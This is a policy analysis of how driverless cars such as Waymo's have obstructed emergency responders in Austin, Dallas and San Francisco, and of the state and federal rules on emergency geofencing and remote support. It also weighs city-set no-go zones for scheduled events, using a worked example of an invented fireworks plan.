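Zo Qadri, whose district includes the bar, and four other council members had written to Waymo on March 11. They called it unacceptable that emergency personnel had to leave their vehicles during an active response to move the company's car. Paige Ellis, who chairs the council's mobility committee, told The Austin Chronicle that it was only a matter of time before such an incident killed someone. Holmes described a Waymo that had entered a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose line and become stuck when the line filled with pressurized water.

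Austin's public dashboard listed 248 incidents involving driverless cars since 2023, ranging from stalls to collisions, though the city has not independently verified them. In July, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported that the regulator had identified a pattern of such interference and was demanding that the companies solve the problem.

The two sides are mostly judging different things. The EMS officials were asked about patients on one night, when the city had sent many crews and another street was open. Ellis and the firefighters were thinking about the next emergency, when there may be fewer crews and no other open street. Both can be right, and the council members' worry can be justified even if the Waymos harmed no patient in March.

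Waymo did not attend the public meeting on April 29. In Axios' *Waymo will skip public meeting on ambulance-blocking robotaxi*, the company said it had already answered all questions in private briefings and given officials a "detailed and confidential overview". Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director of product management at Waymo, thought a public forum was probably not the best way to get into the details. Waymo could have published when it received the city's alert and when it set its avoidance zones without revealing anything about how its cars drive, though she may be right about details of the software.

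### The alert that took half an hour

To request an avoidance zone, Austin's dispatch software automatically emails driverless car companies about an emergency. The city then expects each company to keep its cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (Bray, 2025), a presentation to the city's transportation commission seven months before the shooting. FOX 7 Austin reports that the city makes these requests for incidents likely to draw many first responders, and that each request lasts at least an hour. State law bars Austin from regulating driverless cars, so it can't fine a company that responds slowly or sets a smaller zone.

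Nobody has published the exact time of the alert on March 1. Ellis told FOX 7 Austin that about half an hour passed between dispatch telling the companies to stay clear and the zone taking effect. Waymo replied that it set initial zones as soon as it learned of an incident from the city, and expanded them as the city clarified how serious the incident was. Patterson told the council that the zone was "significantly smaller than the 1,000-foot radius that we were expecting".

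These accounts may be compatible. Waymo could have drawn a small zone quickly and taken half an hour to enlarge it, and Ellis may have meant the time until the larger zone was in place. Even so, the initial zone was too small, too late or both, because a car came within about a block and a half of the bar. The alert can't have preceded the first 911 call, so if Ellis's half hour is right for a full-sized zone, that zone can't have been in place before about 2:28 a.m. By then the car on Nueces Street had been gone for roughly 20 minutes.

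A zone with a 1,000-foot radius covers about 72 acres, while one with a 500-foot radius covers only 18, because area grows with the square of the radius. Even the full 1,000 feet might not have prevented the second blockage, because Sixth and Guadalupe is about three blocks east of the bar, close to the edge of the circle. Ambulances also need clear streets well beyond the scene, and cars that turn back at the boundary may collect just outside it. A zone drawn along ambulance routes would probably work better than a circle, but a dispatcher would have to know those routes in the first few minutes.

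Waymo later enlarged its zones and told FOX 7 Austin that its updated requirements for significant events meet or exceed what the city asks for. It has not published the zones' new dimensions or how quickly it now sets them, and slow zone-setting seems to have been at least as large a problem as their size.

The city asked all the companies to set avoidance zones for serious emergencies, share their disaster plans, join citywide emergency planning and meet regularly about improvements. Holmes had also offered to stage practice scenes for Waymo with hoses and firefighters directing traffic. Waymo had not taken up the offer as of the April meeting.

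### What California now requires

California Vehicle Code section 38751 legally requires much of what Austin requests. The state legislature passed it in 2024 as part of Assembly Bill 1777, and it took effect on July 1, 2026. It applies to companies whose cars operate with no human operator on board. FindLaw reproduces the full text.

The company must run a dedicated emergency phone line whenever its cars are on public roads, and a person must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device that lets an official nearby reach someone within 30 seconds. The person on the phone line must have "situational awareness" of all the company's cars on public roads. This presumably means having a map that shows where the cars are and which have stopped, since nobody can watch more than a thousand cars in San Francisco.

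The person who answers must be able to immobilize the car (hold it still), let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because the statute joins these with "or", a company may argue that one of them is enough. Holding the car still doesn't help if it is blocking an ambulance. Waymo can let an officer drive the car away, as it did in Austin. Tesla could drive its car remotely. It is less clear how an official would get a Zoox vehicle to move, since it has no steering wheel and its software determines whether to follow a suggested path.

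Officials, including dispatchers, police officers and first responders, may also send an emergency geofencing message, which directs a company's cars to leave or avoid an area. The message can identify the location by address, intersection, coordinates or any other reasonable method. It must give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and an official can extend that duration. Section 38751 doesn't set a standard size for the area, so a message that gives only an intersection could lead to the same disagreement as in Austin, where the city expected a larger zone than Waymo drew.

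**The two-minute limit applies only to instructing the fleet.** Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area, but it doesn't have to clear the area in that time. A car at the center of a zone with a 1,000-foot radius, with a straight road out, needs another 68 seconds to reach the edge at 10 miles per hour. At walking pace, about 3 miles per hour, it needs almost four minutes, so it could still be inside nearly six minutes after the company received the message. A car stopped by a crowd may not get out at all.

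The instruction works much better for keeping other cars out. If California's law had applied in Austin, a message sent at 2:00 a.m. would have required an instruction by 2:02, about four minutes before the car stopped on Nueces Street. Waymo would probably have had time to cancel the pickup or move it to another street. A message sent at 2:05 would have been too late. The official's speed therefore matters as much as the company's, which is a reason to use automatic alerts like Austin's. The law seems to allow them, since it lets officials use any commonly available means of communication.

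An agency may also have to wait before it can start sending messages. An official must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. If San Francisco had given notice on July 1, a company could have waited until mid-August to reply. This may explain why neither the city nor Waymo mentioned using the power during the gridlock on July 4, although the two could have agreed to set it up sooner. No public report since then appears to describe an official using the power, so if dispatchers have sent messages, the public doesn't know how quickly the cars responded.

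### Moving the car by hand

The officer in Austin relied on manual override, in which someone at the scene turns off the automated driving system and drives the car. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs the Texas transportation group Farm & City, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that this option did not exist four years earlier. The officer used it to clear the street about a minute and a half after arriving. But at the same pace, one officer would need seven or eight minutes to move five cars like those at Guadalupe, and police arriving at a mass shooting can't easily spare anyone for that long.

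A second Texas case went less smoothly. After a fatal natural gas explosion at an apartment building in Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews. DeLatte reported this from body camera video released in June, in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (2026). According to an AI-generated summary in an OECD incident database, *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), the blockage lasted over three minutes, and a remote dispatcher contributed to the delay by asking for the officer's identification. In March, Dallas was still working out its protocols for driverless cars.

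The company has a reason to ask for identification, even with a building on fire. If anyone could get a car unlocked by claiming to be a police officer, thieves would soon do it, and so would people who wanted to reach a passenger. The check could be quicker if the assistant looked through the car's cameras for a uniform and a patrol car, or accepted a code that the police department had arranged in advance. California's 30-second limit would not shorten the check, because it covers only the time until someone answers.

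Section 38751 requires companies whose cars have an override system to train police and firefighters and give them access to the system in an emergency. That requirement doesn't mention ambulance crews, although they count as first responders for sending a geofencing message. A paramedic in an ambulance stuck behind a Waymo could therefore request an avoidance zone but might have to wait for a police officer or firefighter to move the car. This matters less where paramedics belong to the fire department.

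Override also doesn't work in a car without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Tesla's Cybercab. Austin's first responders completed training for the Cybercab in September. It presents new tactical challenges for them, according to *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026).

San Francisco officials complain instead that override lets companies shift their work onto the public. In December 2025, SFMTA (2025) told the state that dispatchers and responders had waited up to 90 minutes for a company's field staff, in some cases while several vehicles obstructed emergency operations. The agency wrote that police and firefighters should not have to serve as "valets for disabled AVs at taxpayer expense". The state's draft rules had no time limit on field responses, and the agency asked for one.

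Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, wrote for an association of California cities that existing law did not require companies to provide help at the scene. The association supported SB 1246, a state bill on remote staff and local incident technicians that was awaiting an Assembly vote in August. The March version of the bill also covered manual override and emergency procedures (California Senate Committee on Transportation, *Autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

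In October, Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that a new state rule penalizes companies when their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The rule could discourage the 90-minute waits in San Francisco, but half an hour is a very long time in an emergency. The car on Nueces Street was gone in three minutes, so the rule would not have applied to it.

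### The state's rules on remote staff

Section 38751 leaves many details to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which revised its rules for driverless cars after three rounds of public comment between April 2025 and February 2026. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the changes.

The first draft would have kept an avoidance area in place until the agency that requested it cleared it. San Francisco argued in a June 2025 letter that this would burden dispatchers and first responders, who would have to remember to cancel every zone (SFMTA, 2025). The final version follows the statute, so a zone expires when its stated duration ends unless an official extends it. This saves work after small emergencies, but during a long one, a zone may expire while everyone who could extend it is busy.

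The department adopted the definitions of remote assistant and remote driver from SAE's J3016 standard after companies complained that its own did not match industry practice. The first draft would have required a permit for each remote assistant and remote driver. By December, the department had dropped the permit requirement for assistants, and San Francisco did not contest this.

The city was more worried about remote drivers. The department had removed a requirement that they be located in California, and SFMTA asked whether they could work from other countries, and how police would interview one after a serious crash or check whether the person was sober. SFMTA also found no limits on latency, no inspection of the driving equipment and no rule on how many cars one person could drive at once. In its December letter, SFMTA wrote that the revisions still hadn't answered its main questions,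 including how soon a remote driver must be available when a car requests help.

SFMTA's most practical criticism was that the draft relied on companies certifying in their permit applications that they met the 30-second limits. The agency suggested monthly reports showing how many calls companies answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and how many took longer. It had good reason to ask, since two days after it sent the letter, the city's 911 dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on Waymo's hotline during the blackout. Certification has some force because the department can't renew a permit or approve an expansion of the operational design domain without it, but it doesn't show how well a hotline works when many cars stop at once.

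The city also lost an argument over an indicator, visible from outside, that would show responders whether a stopped car would stay put. An earlier draft required one, but the department removed it after the industry objected. SFMTA described a rescue on the approach to a freeway ramp where as many as five or six driverless cars had lined up close to an overturned vehicle with injured people. The crew couldn't quickly confirm that the cars would remain still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the patients. Responders could get the same assurance over a voice link to each car, but someone would have to walk from car to car to ask.

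The final rules count a car as immobilized only if it was operating without a driver. They define manual intervention to include a person driving a car that has controls, or a remote driver supporting one that doesn't. SFMTA had warned that the December definition could leave out a car still waiting for a remote assistant's answer after 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Companies would then not have to report some of the stops that matter most to ambulance crews.

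### Federal and Texas law

Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from San Mateo, has proposed national rules that would go further than California's in several respects. The *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (Mullin, 2026) also sets a 30-second limit for answering emergency calls, but its geofencing provision is stricter.

| | Austin's request | California's section 38751 | Mullin's bill |
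|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | In force since July 1, 2026 | Proposed |
| Who can ask | The city, through its dispatch system | Emergency officials, including dispatchers, police and first responders | First responders and other federal, state, tribal or local agencies |
| Time limit | None published | Issue an instruction within two minutes of receiving the message | Comply within two minutes of the notice going out |
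| Size | 1,000-foot radius | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Duration | At least an hour | Set by the official, who can extend it | Up to 72 hours, with extensions |
| Reason | An emergency with a large response | A "sudden, unexpected occurrence" | An "emergency, disaster, or other safety hazard" |

Under the bill, the two minutes start when the official issues the notice, so a company could not use a delayed email as an excuse. The company must also comply within that time, whereas California requires only an instruction. The bill permits driving solely to remove a car from the zone, which is sensible because cars already inside could not all leave within two minutes, but it sets no time limit for leaving.

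The bill's definition of an unplanned stoppage would also close the gap that worried San Francisco. It covers any car that stops in a travel lane because of its automated driving system and can't proceed without help from remote staff, or any car that interferes with first responders or public transit. Companies would have to give responders guides on how to handle these events and how to move, disable and tow each vehicle. The Department of Transportation would publish the guides online.

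The hotline would have to be running within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and the geofencing duty would start within 180 days. But the department would have two years to write minimum standards for how responders work with the vehicles, and companies would get another year to comply, or two with an exemption, by which time fleets may be many times larger.

Mullin announced the bill on July 28, 2026, and planned to introduce it formally two days later, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026). There is no sign that it has advanced since. Mullin expected support from both parties. Waymo said it backs a federal framework and efforts to standardize how companies work with first responders, but it did not endorse this bill's time limits. Mullin acknowledged that the bill provides no money for the extra training that public safety agencies would need.

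Another federal proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would set national safety standards and require companies to report more data, but The Austin Chronicle notes that parts of it could limit what states and cities may regulate. Depending on the wording, California might have to defend its own emergency rules.

Texas has chosen a lighter approach. A 2017 law, SB 2205, reserves regulation of driverless cars to the state. A 2025 law, SB 2807, requires companies to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before carrying passengers commercially. That law took practical effect on May 28, 2026, three months after the shooting. A company must certify that its cars can obey traffic law and submit a plan telling first responders how to contact its support staff, recognize whether a car is driving itself, and remove it safely from the road. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules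 after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new requirements to cases of robotaxis blocking responders.

The department can suspend or revoke an authorization, which is a serious threat to a company with a large business in the state. But the published descriptions of the Texas rules include no deadline for answering a call or setting an avoidance zone. On March 1, Austin's responders already had a way to contact Waymo and knew how to move its cars. They lacked an avoidance zone that was large enough and in place soon enough, and the new plan doesn't guarantee one. City officials have asked the state to let the department restrict a company's operations immediately after a serious crash and to let police issue digital tickets to driverless cars more quickly.

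California's stronger power depends on what counts as an emergency. Section 38751 defines it as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to prevent or limit harm to life, health, property or essential public services. A shooting outside a bar clearly qualifies, but a fireworks show that the city announced 19 days earlier probably does not.

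## Should no-go zones be set before scheduled events?

On Sunday, September 20, 2026, an empty Waymo drove between two rows of tents at the South Pearl Street Farmers Market in Denver while vendors were setting up. The market is a regular Sunday event, and its organizers had put out barricades and a "Road Closed" sign. A no-go zone for the market on the car's map would probably have kept it away, if someone had entered the right hours.

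### How the car got past the barricades

WGAU's *Driverless Waymo rolls through Denver farmers market* (2026) reports that the closure sign stood on one side of the street, while the other side stayed open for vendors. Nicole Jarman, who manages the market, said the Waymo followed a vendor past the sign and barricades and then turned onto South Pearl Street. TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026) reports that staff had moved the barricades aside to let vendors' vehicles through. The two outlets put the car's arrival at about 8:15 and 8:40 a.m., both before the market opened at 9.

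A human driver might also have followed the vendor through the gap, but would soon have noticed the tents, and a stallholder could have knocked on the window. Nobody was hurt, and Carscoops' *Driverless Waymo Crashes Denver Farmers Market, Thankfully Not Literally* describes the Waymo moving slowly, signaling and avoiding obstacles. The organizers didn't know how to stop or redirect it, so they followed it and shouted warnings to people ahead.

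Staff said they guided the car out, while Waymo said its system recognized the situation and maneuvered out. Both accounts may be true if the car was searching for an exit and staff cleared one. None of these reports mentions a remote assistant. A car that detects a clear path between two rows of tents may not request remote help.

Waymo also said the car was already heading for a destination on South Pearl Street when setup began. That could explain the original route, but not why the car kept to it after the street had filled with tents. The cars' map may have lacked the market, or shown the closure as starting at 9. Waymo has not said which. For a regular event, either mistake would be easy to fix with one recurring map entry that begins when the first vendor arrives and covers the whole season.

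The market was also a predictable destination. In Waymo's announcement of its Denver service, Mayor Mike Johnston named the farmer's market among the places people might ride to. A no-go zone there needs a drop-off point nearby, or riders will keep requesting a street the car can't enter.

Colorado law does not let police cite a driverless car for this. The city told Jarman that its transportation department would ask Waymo what market workers should do next time. Neither side had much experience to draw on. In August, Waymo was still testing its driverless cars in Denver with employees as passengers, according to Krystal 93's *Driverless Waymos are now cruising around Denver* (2026).

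### What operators do at big events

Operators often send more cars to a big event. Before the Super Bowl in February 2026, Waymo planned to put more of its fleet near Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, according to *Waymo may have leverage over human drivers during Super Bowl-level events* (2026). Ride-hailing companies have to offer human drivers incentives to go where demand is high, but Waymo can dispatch its cars directly and could keep them away just as easily.

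The Super Bowl's organizers decided where ride-hailing cars could stop. The NFL's *Super Bowl LX Transportation* lists two geofences for stadium drop-offs before the game, one for each side. The City of Santa Clara's *Super Bowl LX News and Updates* (2025) announced the first road closures on December 18, which was 18 days before they began. San Francisco gave almost the same notice of its July 4 fireworks, so notice alone can't explain why the two events went so differently for Waymo.

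The length of the closures may have mattered more. Santa Clara planned to close Stars and Stripes Drive, next to the stadium, from January 5 to February 22, so an operator had more than a month before the game to find and correct a mistake in its map, which a one-evening closure doesn't allow. Levi's Stadium also hosts large crowds regularly, whereas San Francisco had moved its fireworks to a corner of the city with few roads out.

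Waymo's service area did not include the stadium during the 2023 Super Bowl near Phoenix. This in effect created a no-go zone around the game, although nobody had drawn one for that purpose. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis to shuttle Super Bowl fans in Phoenix* (2023) reported that the company offered rides downtown and from a station serving the airport, and treated the weekend as a chance to stress-test its service.

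More recently, Waymo (2026) announced a dedicated pick-up and drop-off area at Allegiant Stadium in Las Vegas and described taking fans to World Cup games in Houston. Without figures from Waymo on how many cars needed help at its big events, the main independent evidence that they went well is the lack of reports of problems like those on July 4. The lack of reports is some evidence, since a line of stalled robotaxis outside a World Cup game would have been hard to miss.

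Festivals can also cause trouble far from the venue. The Cruise cars that stalled in North Beach in August 2023 were across the city from the festival that Cruise blamed, so a no-go zone around the festival would not have covered the place where they stalled.

Austin tried a simpler approach that October and asked Cruise to keep its cars off the streets on Halloween. A no-go zone is little use that night because children in dark costumes may be crossing any residential street, so a city can only ask for fewer cars, lower speeds or no service. Austin couldn't enforce its request because, as the Austin Monitor reported, Texas law had taken away the city's power to regulate driverless cars, demand data from their operators or geofence them. Cruise then paused its driverless service nationwide before the holiday because of the dragging crash in San Francisco, so the city never learned whether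 a voluntary request would work.

### How a closure reaches the car

To close a street, an event organizer usually applies for a permit, the city approves the streets and hours, and staff announce them on a web page, in an email or on a PDF map. Someone at the fleet operator then has to find the announcement and draw the closure on the fleet's map. Santa Clara sends its stadium traffic advisories by email or text alert 24 to 48 hours before an event. That is ample notice for a person planning a drive, but less so for a company that may have hundreds of closures to enter across many cities each week.

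Operators don't have to redraw closures by hand if they are published through the Work Zone Data Exchange, the federal scheme for sharing road works in machine-readable form. Each record gives the map coordinates of a stretch of road, the start and end times of the work, and which lanes are open. It can also show whether someone has confirmed those times. A city could publish a street fair closure in much the same format, and an operator's software could load it automatically.

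NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transportation officials, points cities to open-source tools that can carry such a feed and automatic stay-away zones around emergencies. It also warns that robotaxis interpret road closures differently from people, and recommends that cities give permit holders a fact sheet on marking closures so that the cars can process them. Denver officials contributed to the guide, which appeared about six months before the Waymo entered the market.

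The guide also states that companies must handle streets as they are, and that "the onus is not on cities" to rebuild them for automation. This is reasonable, as it would be unfair to expect market volunteers to become experts in robotaxi software. But a half-open barricade is unclear to human drivers too, and a one-page sheet telling organizers to close the gap after each van costs very little.

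A feed lists the hours on the permit, but the street may be blocked before or after them. If the Denver permit had listed a 9 a.m. start and the city had published it accurately, the car would still have found tents at 8:15. The record needs to include setup and cleanup hours as well as event hours. The organizer could also send a message when the first barricade goes up and another when the last comes down. Cities then need a fallback in case the organizer forgets, and the simplest is to treat the street as closed for the full permitted period.

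### Ways to limit cars at an event

A city or operator can do much less than ban driverless cars from an entire district.

| Design | What the cars may do | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Nothing inside the boundary | Streets closed to all traffic, such as a market | Riders lose door-to-door service |
| Buffer | Stay a few blocks outside the closed streets | Crowds that spill beyond the barricades | Takes in many homes and businesses |
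| Drop-off only | Bring people in but not collect them | Shows that end at a fixed time | Riders need another way home |
| Moved pick-up points | Stop only at chosen places outside the crowd | Stadiums and large parks | A longer walk, and lines at the stops |
| Cap on cars | Enter until a set number are inside | Districts with few exits | Several companies have to share the limit |
| Staff on site | Enter when a person lets them | Narrow entrances and changing crowds | Wages, and staff the cars will obey |

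Buffers quickly enlarge the area that loses service. Adding 500 feet to the radius of a 1,000-foot-radius circle like Austin's more than doubles its area, to 162 acres. People who live in the added ring lose service even though the event may barely affect their street.

Allowing drop-offs but banning pick-ups near the exits may provide most of the benefit of a full ban, because pick-ups after an event can need much more curb space. Suppose 1,200 cars bring people to a show over four hours, and each occupies a curb space for two minutes. Ten spaces are enough if the cars arrive evenly. If the same riders all want to leave within an hour, and each pick-up takes five minutes because people have to find their car, they need 100 spaces.

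A cap on the number of driverless cars in an area limits how many can get stuck there, and nobody has to predict where the crowd will go. On July 4, 30 driverless cars got stuck in one parking area of a park, which couldn't have happened if only 15 had been allowed in the park at once. The cap has to cover all the companies together, so somebody has to divide it among them.

Seattle uses pedestrian counts to decide when staff should restrict vehicle access at Pike Place Market. The City of Seattle's *Pike Place Market Street Access Project* sets out the rules for October 2026 to March 2027. Staff at the entrance admit only authorized vehicles from 11 a.m. to 4 p.m., Friday to Sunday. The street has no access limits from Monday to Thursday. The market usually has more than 3,300 visitors an hour during the restricted hours, and fewer on average during the week.

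The rule applies to every vehicle, with or without a driver. One person doing the same job on South Pearl Street could have moved the barricade back into place after each van passed. A Waymo should recognize a barricade across its lane, even if it doesn't recognize a market worker's authority to wave it away.

### What zones would prevent

With an event zone in place, the car doesn't have to detect when a street is becoming too crowded, but planners still don't know exactly when the streets will fill. They know when a fireworks show starts, but thousands of people may arrive two hours early or stay for music afterward. Planners can allow for this by starting the zone early and ending it late, though the service will lose some additional rides.

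Zones would also reduce the demand for remote help when it is highest. If 200 cars were in a crowd and each needed a minute of advice every three minutes, they would keep about 67 assistants fully occupied, nearly as many as Waymo had on duty for its whole fleet in February. Cars outside the zone may still need help with the heavy traffic, but they have other streets to turn into, so an assistant's suggestion is more likely to be usable.

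The strongest argument for setting zones in advance is that a city can choose an ambulance route to the hospital before the event and keep driverless cars off its full length, which a dispatcher can hardly do in the first minutes of an emergency. But a route without robotaxis can still be full of other cars. On July 4, ordinary congestion seems to have begun before most of the Waymos got stuck. If ambulances must be able to get through, the city should close the route to all private traffic and keep the driverless zone as a backup in case a driverless car misses the barricade.

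### What riders and cities would lose

Driverless cars are useful on event nights, especially for people who can't or shouldn't drive. Axios noted that officials typically see a spike in deadly crashes on Super Bowl Sunday. According to CPUC records, LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, the National Federation of the Blind of California and Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported Waymo's latest California expansion. They were writing about the service in general, but a no-go zone would remove some of the benefit they value.

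Moving the pick-up point preserves most of this. Someone who has been drinking can usually manage a half-mile walk, which takes about ten minutes, but a person with a cane or a wheelchair may not be able to, especially against a crowd. The city could run an accessible shuttle to the pick-up point or admit human-driven wheelchair taxis. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, observes that people have so far tended to be better than robots at handling the wide range of human mobility needs. That supports admitting the taxis, but some blind riders may still prefer a driverless car because there is no driver to refuse their guide dog. An accessible drop-off bay just inside the boundary, with staff to keep it clear, would serve them better.

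Cars that can't enter a no-go zone may gather at its edge, where their riders are also waiting. If the zone ends at a busy junction, it could move the jam there. Planners can spread pick-ups over several streets and have the app stop accepting bookings at any pick-up point that is full. They can also put the boundary at junctions where cars can turn away, so that a car refused entry doesn't have to make a U-turn in front of the cars behind it.

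An operator with an outdated map may miss a zone that the city has moved, or keep cars away for hours after the street reopens. Starting a zone late is worse than ending it late. If it starts an hour late, the cars may be among the crowd before anyone notices, whereas leaving up a zone that blocks 200 rides an hour for an extra hour inconveniences a few hundred people. Every zone should have a fixed expiry time, and the operator should send each boundary back to the city as it appears on the cars' map, so that city staff could spot a missing street before the event.

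Another objection is that companies kept away from crowds have less reason to get better at handling them. Waymo used the Phoenix Super Bowl as a stress test, which a ban would have prevented. But companies would still have plenty of reason to improve, because their cars have to cope with protests, power cuts and shootings, which happen without notice. Operators can also gain experience at planned events by putting a trained driver at the wheel. Regulators could give companies a commercial reason to improve by relaxing the zones for those that pass tests like the ones Mayor Lurie proposed.

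Where the problem is too many vehicles, a city should restrict everyone, since a hundred Ubers can fill a street as easily as a hundred Waymos. Operators could fairly object if only their driverless cars were kept out. Human drivers often face limits at events already. Lyft's *Super Bowl LX* directed rides for a pre-game party to one parking lot at the Cow Palace, and the closures around the stadium applied to all drivers. A stricter rule for driverless cars makes sense where the risk is that many of them will stop for the same reason and nobody nearby can move them.

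A no-go zone makes the most sense where the city has already closed the street to traffic, because the operator loses almost nothing by mapping the closure. It also suits very large crowds in places with few exits, if riders can still reach a car at the edge of the zone. For an ordinary sold-out game at a stadium with its own pick-up area, a full exclusion would probably cause more problems than it prevented.

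### Who should decide

Operators can set a zone within minutes and need nobody's permission. They also know how many cars they have nearby and how well those cars handle crowds. But zones are most useful on the evenings when demand for rides is highest, so a company that withdraws early loses fares to competitors that stay. In Los Angeles in 2025, Waymo suspended downtown service only after people had burned some of its cars.

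Cities have better information about events because they issue the event permits, but many lack the authority to act on it. According to NACTO's guide, Florida and Texas bar all local rules on robotaxis, while California keeps robotaxi permitting at the state level. NACTO expected states such as Washington and Illinois to create systems that would give cities some control. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) reported in July that driverless-car bills had failed in both states, as well as in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon and Virginia. Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans were trying to write their own ordinances instead.

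Portland's draft rules come closest to a city-led system for events. BikePortland's *Robotaxis will need to jump through these hoops* reports that companies should work with the city to integrate its data on street closures. The city could use permits to limit fleet size, and could suspend or revoke those permits. Companies would also pay the same permit and per-trip fees as taxis, Uber and Lyft, which could help pay the staff who keep the closure data current. The city could propose these rules because a bill that would have overridden local control died in the Oregon legislature.

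California cities have no comparable power, and the state's emergency geofencing law doesn't cover planned events. Since July 1, 2026, though, the Department of Motor Vehicles has been able to restrict a company's fleet size, location, speed and operation in bad weather when public safety requires it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A restriction on location could presumably apply to a few streets for one evening. But the department can't sensibly review every parade and street fair in the state, and it would depend on cities for the details.

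San Diego's transit agency told the California Public Utilities Commission that cities and counties should have a say in whether driverless services come to their communities. Waymo replied that the commission had already declined to give cities a veto because doing so would create a patchwork of local rules. Commission staff left the question to the broader rulemaking, R.25-08-013.

The patchwork objection is much weaker against event zones than against permits. A company can't easily build different software for every city, but its cars already have to deal with street closures that vary by city. If all cities publish zones in the same format, the cars can treat a new zone like any other closure.

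The best arrangement would probably give each party the decisions it knows most about. The state would require operators to obey zones that meet set conditions, such as two weeks' notice, a maximum size, a fixed end time and a published reason. The city would draw the boundary and choose the pick-up points. Operators could add stricter limits of their own and appeal to the state if a city used zones to shut them out of profitable districts. They would also have to report afterward how many of their cars entered the zone, which few cities can find out today.

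### A plan for an invented fireworks show

Suppose 60,000 people are expected at a waterfront park with three access streets for fireworks from 9:30 to 9:50 p.m. The figures in this plan are made up, but they show which decisions depend on each other.

The city closes the road along the water to all traffic. The no-go zone for driverless cars reaches half a mile inland, to the first junctions where a car can turn left or right instead of having to turn around. It extends a mile inland along the access street that serves as the ambulance route, as far as the main road. Four pick-up points lie outside the zone, on different streets. With ten spaces each and five minutes per pick-up, they can handle up to 480 cars an hour.

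| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before | The city publishes the boundary, hours and pick-up points, and each operator returns the boundary as its cars' map shows it |
| 5:45 p.m. | Cars without manual controls take no more bookings into the zone |
| 6:45 p.m. | All other driverless cars stop taking bookings into or out of the zone |
| 7:15 p.m. | The last riders arrive |
| 7:30 p.m. | The zone should be empty, before the streets fill |
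| 9:30 to 9:50 p.m. | Fireworks |
| Midnight | The zone opens if the crowd has gone |
| 1 a.m. | The zone expires unless the city extends it |

Planners can work out these times by counting back from when they expect the streets to fill, here 7:30. A rider who books at 6:45 may wait ten minutes for a car and ride for 20, arriving at 7:15. At 5 miles per hour, the empty car then takes six minutes to drive the half mile to the boundary, so it gets out nine minutes early. The end time depends on how quickly people can leave. If 500 people a minute can get out through the surrounding streets, a crowd of 60,000 needs two hours, until 11:50. Opening the zone when the fireworks stop would send cars in just as the crowd starts to leave.

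Cars still inside the zone at 7:30 need individual decisions. A car with a clear street ahead should leave. One that is legally parked away from the ambulance route should stay there until midnight, because sending it into a street that is filling up could create the problem the zone is meant to prevent. If a car is stuck in a traffic lane, someone has to move it by hand. A tow truck may not get through, so the operators station six people on foot inside the zone. These people can't drive cars without steering wheels, so those cars stop entering an hour earlier.

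The battery rule also covers cars working near the boundary, because they could get stuck in a jam too. Suppose a car has 80 kilowatt-hours of usable capacity and draws 5 kilowatts while standing still. Five hours in traffic would use 25 kilowatt-hours. A ten-mile drive back to the depot would use about 3.5 more, and a safety margin of 10% of capacity adds 8. The total is 36.5 kilowatt-hours, or 46% of capacity. Operators could round this up and send only cars that are at least half charged.

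The city also draws a larger zone in advance, a quarter of a mile wider, so that nobody has to draw one at 9 p.m. This zone takes effect if three driverless cars near the boundary have each been stopped for more than five minutes, or if traffic on an access street stays below 5 miles per hour for ten minutes. Both the city's traffic center and the operators can see these signs, and either can activate the larger zone.

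Agreeing beforehand on what triggers the wider zone saves time. Suppose one driverless car a minute turns into the busiest street. If staff take five minutes to notice the problem, five to discuss it and two to instruct the fleet, 12 more cars arrive, compared with seven if no discussion is needed. A false alarm makes some riders walk farther, so the wider zone lapses after half an hour unless traffic is still slow. If an ambulance can't get through, officials in California could also use the emergency power, even at a planned event.

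The zone would affect about 1,050 rides if demand averaged 200 an hour from 6:45 until midnight. If three quarters of those riders accept one of the outside pick-up points and the rest give up, the operators lose about $5,250 in fares at $20 a ride. The riders who accept walk an extra eight minutes, which adds about $1,600 with 1.5 people per ride and their time valued at $10 an hour. Six field staff for seven hours at $50 an hour cost $2,100, bringing the total to roughly $9,000.

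Delaying 60,000 people by ten minutes wastes 10,000 hours, worth $100,000 at the same rate. The zone would therefore pay for itself if it had about a 9% chance of preventing such a delay. This estimate leaves out the two most serious possibilities, that an ambulance arrives too late and that a rider gives up on a robotaxi and drives home drunk. Operators could help cities estimate the second by publishing how many people cancel when the app moves their pick-up point several blocks away.
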